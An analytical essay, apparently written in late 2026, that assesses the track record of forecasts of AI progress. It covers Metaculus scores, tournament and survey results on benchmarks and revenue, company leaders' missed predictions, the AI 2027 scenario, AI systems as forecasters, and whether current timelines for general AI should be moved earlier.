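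Until an event happens, forecasts of its date can be scored only for dates that have passed, so whoever gave it the lowest probability is always ahead. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 10 October 2026. It didn't, so that part of their forecast gets a Brier score of 0.06, where lower is better. A sceptic who had said 2% would score almost zero. But if a company announces a qualifying system at the end of 2028, the Metaculus forecast of a 50% chance by April 2030 would score 0.25, while a sceptic who had said 8% would score 0.85.

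Forecasts on AI questions also tend to be right or wrong together, because the same few advances affect most of the questions. If the errors on *N* questions have an average correlation of *r*, the questions provide about as much evidence as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 64 questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than ten.

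### Metaculus's record up to 2023

Forecasts in an early Metaculus tournament on AI, held from December 2018 to December 2019, had an average Brier score of 0.146. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reported this score while many of the tournament's questions were still open, and the questions that resolve first may well be the easiest to forecast.

In May 2023, Metaculus published a study of all its settled AI questions, partly in reply to a critic who had called its performance close to chance.

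| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions | 88 questions about numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| A forecaster with no information | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The "Metaculus Prediction" gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100%. This helped on yes-or-no questions but not on other questions. In the discussion of the study, a Metaculus employee said the crowd had been overconfident in its worst misses on those other questions.

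The community prediction scored 17% better than an uninformed forecaster on yes-or-no questions and 44% better on the rest. The 44% figure overstates the community's skill, because the uninformed forecaster spreads probability evenly over every value the question allows, including implausible ones. In a simulation, Metaculus found that a perfectly calibrated community would score worse than the actual 0.207 on yes-or-no questions nearly a quarter of the time. The score is therefore compatible with good calibration but doesn't establish it. The simulation treated the 64 questions as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

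Many of these questions covered laws, funding, company strategy and the popularity of research fields, and had little to do with AI's abilities. Someone could forecast all those topics well without being able to predict when a machine would pass a two-hour Turing test.

Prieto (2023) examined the accuracy of AI forecasts by topic in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The charity Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 forecasts with prizes for accuracy, and 69 had settled by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias in either direction.

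Forecasts that were too high tended to be far too high. When the true value fell below the median forecast, it was in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution more than half the time. For a well-calibrated crowd, that should happen in only one in five of those cases.

Prieto says the crowd narrowly beat chance, since about 70% of its forecasts scored better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. This is less damning than it sounds because, as a Metaculus employee replied, even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three. The rest of the time, the dice land on an unlikely total. But the tournament's forecasters scored much lower than Metaculus users usually do on numerical questions, either because AI is harder to predict or because many of these questions closed more than a year before the answer was known.

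### Progress that came sooner than expected

In an experiment from 2021 to 2023, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked people to forecast benchmark scores. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition math problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt's finding that the real scores were in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". If that happens repeatedly, forecasters' ranges are too narrow as well as too low.

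The 2022 persuasion tournament had the same problem. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and four of those 38 were about what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
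|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were also surprised, but less so. They had given each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, multiplying those ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If all four came from a single trend, the improvement of language models, the odds would be closer to 3 to 1. The lower figure is closer to correct, because three of the four tests involve written mathematics or multiple-choice questions on which the same models improved at the same time.

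The superforecasters were too optimistic about another technology in the same tournament. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The underestimates therefore seem specific to AI, which makes them harder to explain as ordinary caution.

AI Impacts' survey of researchers allows a rare check of forecasts over a longer period. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to beat professional game testers at all Atari games by 2026, without game-specific knowledge. In 2020, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced a system that beat the human standard on the 57 Atari games researchers normally use. Grace (2020) concluded in *Atari early* that the task had probably become feasible. This conclusion required some judgement, because there are hundreds of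 Atari games and the professional testers had only about two hours' practice on each.

The Atari milestone happened six years before the researchers' median date, around the date by which they had given it a 10% chance. This alone doesn't show that they were poorly calibrated, because the survey covered 32 tasks, and about three should happen by their 10% dates if the forecasts were well calibrated. People also notice the early ones first. Only about 40 researchers answered the Atari question, and Grace advised waiting for more results before drawing conclusions.

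The largest miss was in mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before researchers' median forecast of 2054. The median alone doesn't show how surprised the researchers should have been, since they may have given some probability to a solution within a few years. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. That forecast, made only a few months before the problem was solved, has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible.

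#### The yearly surveys

The 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey, mostly junior people working in AI, did better. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 81% |
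| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Four of the five benchmark results were above the forecast, but two were only slightly above it. Even if the forecasts were unbiased, at least four of the five results would be above them about one time in five. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. About two-thirds of the participants answered after the announcement, which gave them a useful hint.

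Forecasters' biggest error was underestimating revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19 billion. Epoch AI calculates that revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, but her revenue forecast of $17 billion was also far off. In Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecasts were too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath. Forecasters who had read about earlier underestimates could evidently overcorrect.

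The 2026 survey closed in January, and its final results won't be known until the year ends. Cotra's published predictions for 2026 give an early idea of how such forecasts are doing. She expected AI to score about 80% on FrontierMath by December, but Todd reports that it had reached 94% by September. Her median for the three companies' combined revenue was $110 billion, within a range from $60 billion to $300 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic had together passed $100 billion by July. Her forecast looks closer for Epoch AI's index of AI ability, which combines dozens of benchmarks and for which her median was 169. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the index at 161 and rising by 15 points a year, which would take it to about 167 by the end of December.

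She also listed five harder tasks and gave AI only about a 20% chance of managing each by the end of 2026. One was the journal paper, which she had changed her mind about by the summer. If her 20% was well calibrated, AI should manage about one of the five.

#### The 2026 panel and Todd's review

In its spring 2026 survey of the LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, already above the public's median and slightly below the other two.

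The experts' forecast implied that the record would double about every seven months, but it doubled in under three weeks. However, Todd dates the achievement itself to April. The model may therefore have had the ability while METR's published record was still 1.5 hours, in which case the panellists started from an outdated figure. Forecasters of the two-hour Turing test have no score to start from.

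In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and many come from one panel, so the review can't show how large the bias is across all AI questions. But in the 2022 tournament, too, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did.

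Todd had made formal forecasts on the panel too. Three of the results fell within his stated ranges, and the other two were much higher than he had expected. He blames two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he had assumed a pace about halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also expected benchmark scores to grow by a fixed number of points, when they behaved more like they were multiplying. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 10% after another year and a half, while doubling the score every six months gives 32%.

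### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known predictions about AI come from people who run AI companies, and many of those have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026, four of them as wrong. Three of the four were company leaders' predictions for 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce. In the fourth, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

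Five predictions is a very small sample, and the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing ones. The only one that came true was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Todd suggests correcting the leaders' dates, since what they expected within six months has typically taken six to eighteen months.

AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. Most forecasters predicted this correctly, though people who expected rapid AI progress might have guessed that the effects would be larger. The 2025 survey's forecasters overestimated public concern, as the table shows. People can therefore correctly predict that AI will become much more capable and still misjudge how soon anyone outside the field will react.

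*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast of rapid AI progress that anyone has checked. It described month by month how AI might automate its own research by 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario forecast. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had revised this estimate to 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, progress forecast to take 24 months would take 32.

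*AI 2027* overestimated how well AI would repair software, predicting a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. It also overestimated OpenAI's valuation and how much AI was speeding up research. Its largest error was on public attention to AI, which barely rose in the survey it used. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

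The scenario described what the group considered the single most likely course of events, which usually comes earlier than the median, so if events run somewhat behind it, that is not a sign of poor calibration. At the time, Lifland's own median for an AI better than the best human programmers was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. He had added time to allow for unnoticed flaws in the model, and Lifland and colleagues report that he now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

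Comparing the sizes of the errors is misleading, because the full error in a forecast that was too early isn't known until the event happens. Company leaders have been wrong by a year or so, while researchers were wrong by 28 years about mathematics. But a forecast of 2025 can't yet be more than two years too early, however wrong it turns out to be, whereas a forecast of 2054 is 28 years out if the event happens now. If in 2060 AI still can't do what Musk described, that error will be larger than the one about mathematics.

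### Whether short-range skill carries over

The median forecast date on the general AI question is more than three years away, and was once more than thirty years away. Little research shows whether people who are good at forecasting one year ahead are also good at forecasting ten years ahead. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, found little work on how well long-term forecasts perform, defining long-term as more than five years. The experts it consulted ranked how to check forecasts as the most important question on the agenda and the most feasible to study. Six years later, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still describes that question as an open problem.

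A US government tournament from 2011 to 2015 showed that organisers can identify unusually accurate forecasters by keeping score. Its questions settled quickly, so participants learned from their mistakes, but nobody gets such quick feedback on a forecast about 2040. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that these unusually accurate forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

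Prieto found no clear loss of accuracy between AI questions that settled within a year and those that took about two. This is mildly encouraging, but the range of times is narrow, and the questions with the longest waits were still open, so they could not be scored.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurately participants in the persuasion tournament had answered the short-range questions that had been settled with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate participants were about as worried as the others, so their record gives no reason to prefer the higher or the lower risk estimates.

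Similarly, forecasters in the 2025 survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The typical forecaster was about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030, but this doesn't show that AI is on course for 2030, because forecasters with later dates were just as accurate on benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls that inference naive.

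One reason is that two people can predict the same benchmark scores for next year but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Erdil expects human-level AI to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Even if both of them predict a benchmark result accurately, it can't settle their disagreement.

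Habits that work on short-range questions may also hurt accuracy over longer periods. In the persuasion tournament, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so expecting little change was usually right. It would be a bad mistake on a question about a technology whose abilities double several times before the deadline. That could explain why superforecasters matched the experts overall but did worse on AI.

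More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after people answered them. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' forecast, but a "no" would be very little evidence either way, because both groups expected it.

### AI systems as forecasters

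AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. These systems use language models to search for information, make several forecasts and combine them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest, including first. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, and says the contest results are more like exhibition matches than a strict test.

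The comparison with superforecasters has weaknesses. The institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and compares them with newer systems using a statistical adjustment, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

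The systems may also be copying market prices. On some questions, ForecastBench gives them the current price from a prediction market, and one model's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 entrants. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat it either. A system that reproduces market prices would add little to a forecast of general AI, because anyone can look up the price.

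AI forecasters have the same bias as people about AI progress. Both AI and human forecasters gave the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail. AI forecasters may have inherited the error because they learn from human writing and start from the same historical rates. Their agreement with human superforecasters therefore shouldn't count as independent support for a late date.

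AI systems could still help, because they can answer thousands of related questions cheaply. The general AI question depends on how its requirements are connected, and a system could estimate, for instance, the chance that a robot will build the model car by 2030 if a machine passes the Turing test in 2028. But about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander's contacts expect gradual improvement but still consider the systems worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

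### Whether to move today's dates earlier

If forecasters have repeatedly expected AI progress to come later than it did, moving a current median forecast earlier seems a natural correction. Many of the misses reflect the same improvement in language models, but several groups have now made this error, in forecasts from 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026, so it probably isn't just bad luck.

It is less clear how far the correction applies to a Turing test. Forecasters have underestimated scores on tests that a laboratory can run cheaply and improve on quickly. Holding a conversation is much like the abilities those tests measure, and developers could train models for it in the same way if they wanted to. But a two-hour test also needs judges, human foils and an organiser, and the general AI question requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Forecasters have no comparable record of expecting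 those things too late, and in Prieto's data they were too optimistic about everything except benchmarks.

Forecasters may also have made the correction already. Todd says he had fixed his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Metaculus's median date for general AI has moved nearly three years earlier since June. Subtracting more years now because of what happened in mathematics this autumn may count the same evidence twice. But not everyone has caught up, since the LEAP panel in April and the Millennium forecast in the summer still underestimated the pace of progress.

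By a rough calculation, a reasonable correction for bias would move the Metaculus median about seven months earlier, on a question whose quartiles are more than eight years apart. The current median is 3.4 years away. Suppose the forecasters are equally likely to be unbiased now or to still overestimate the wait by 50%. If they still overestimate it, the true median would be 2.2 years away, in early 2029. For a typical long-tailed curve, giving the two cases equal weight puts the median about 2.7 years away, around September 2029.

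There is more reason to correct the superforecasters' dates, because their record on AI is worse. There is also more reason to correct the date when a machine could hold the conversation than the date when the general AI question resolves. A seven-month correction is probably too large for the general AI question, which also requires a robot to assemble a model Ferrari, and faster progress in language models wouldn't by itself make that possible.
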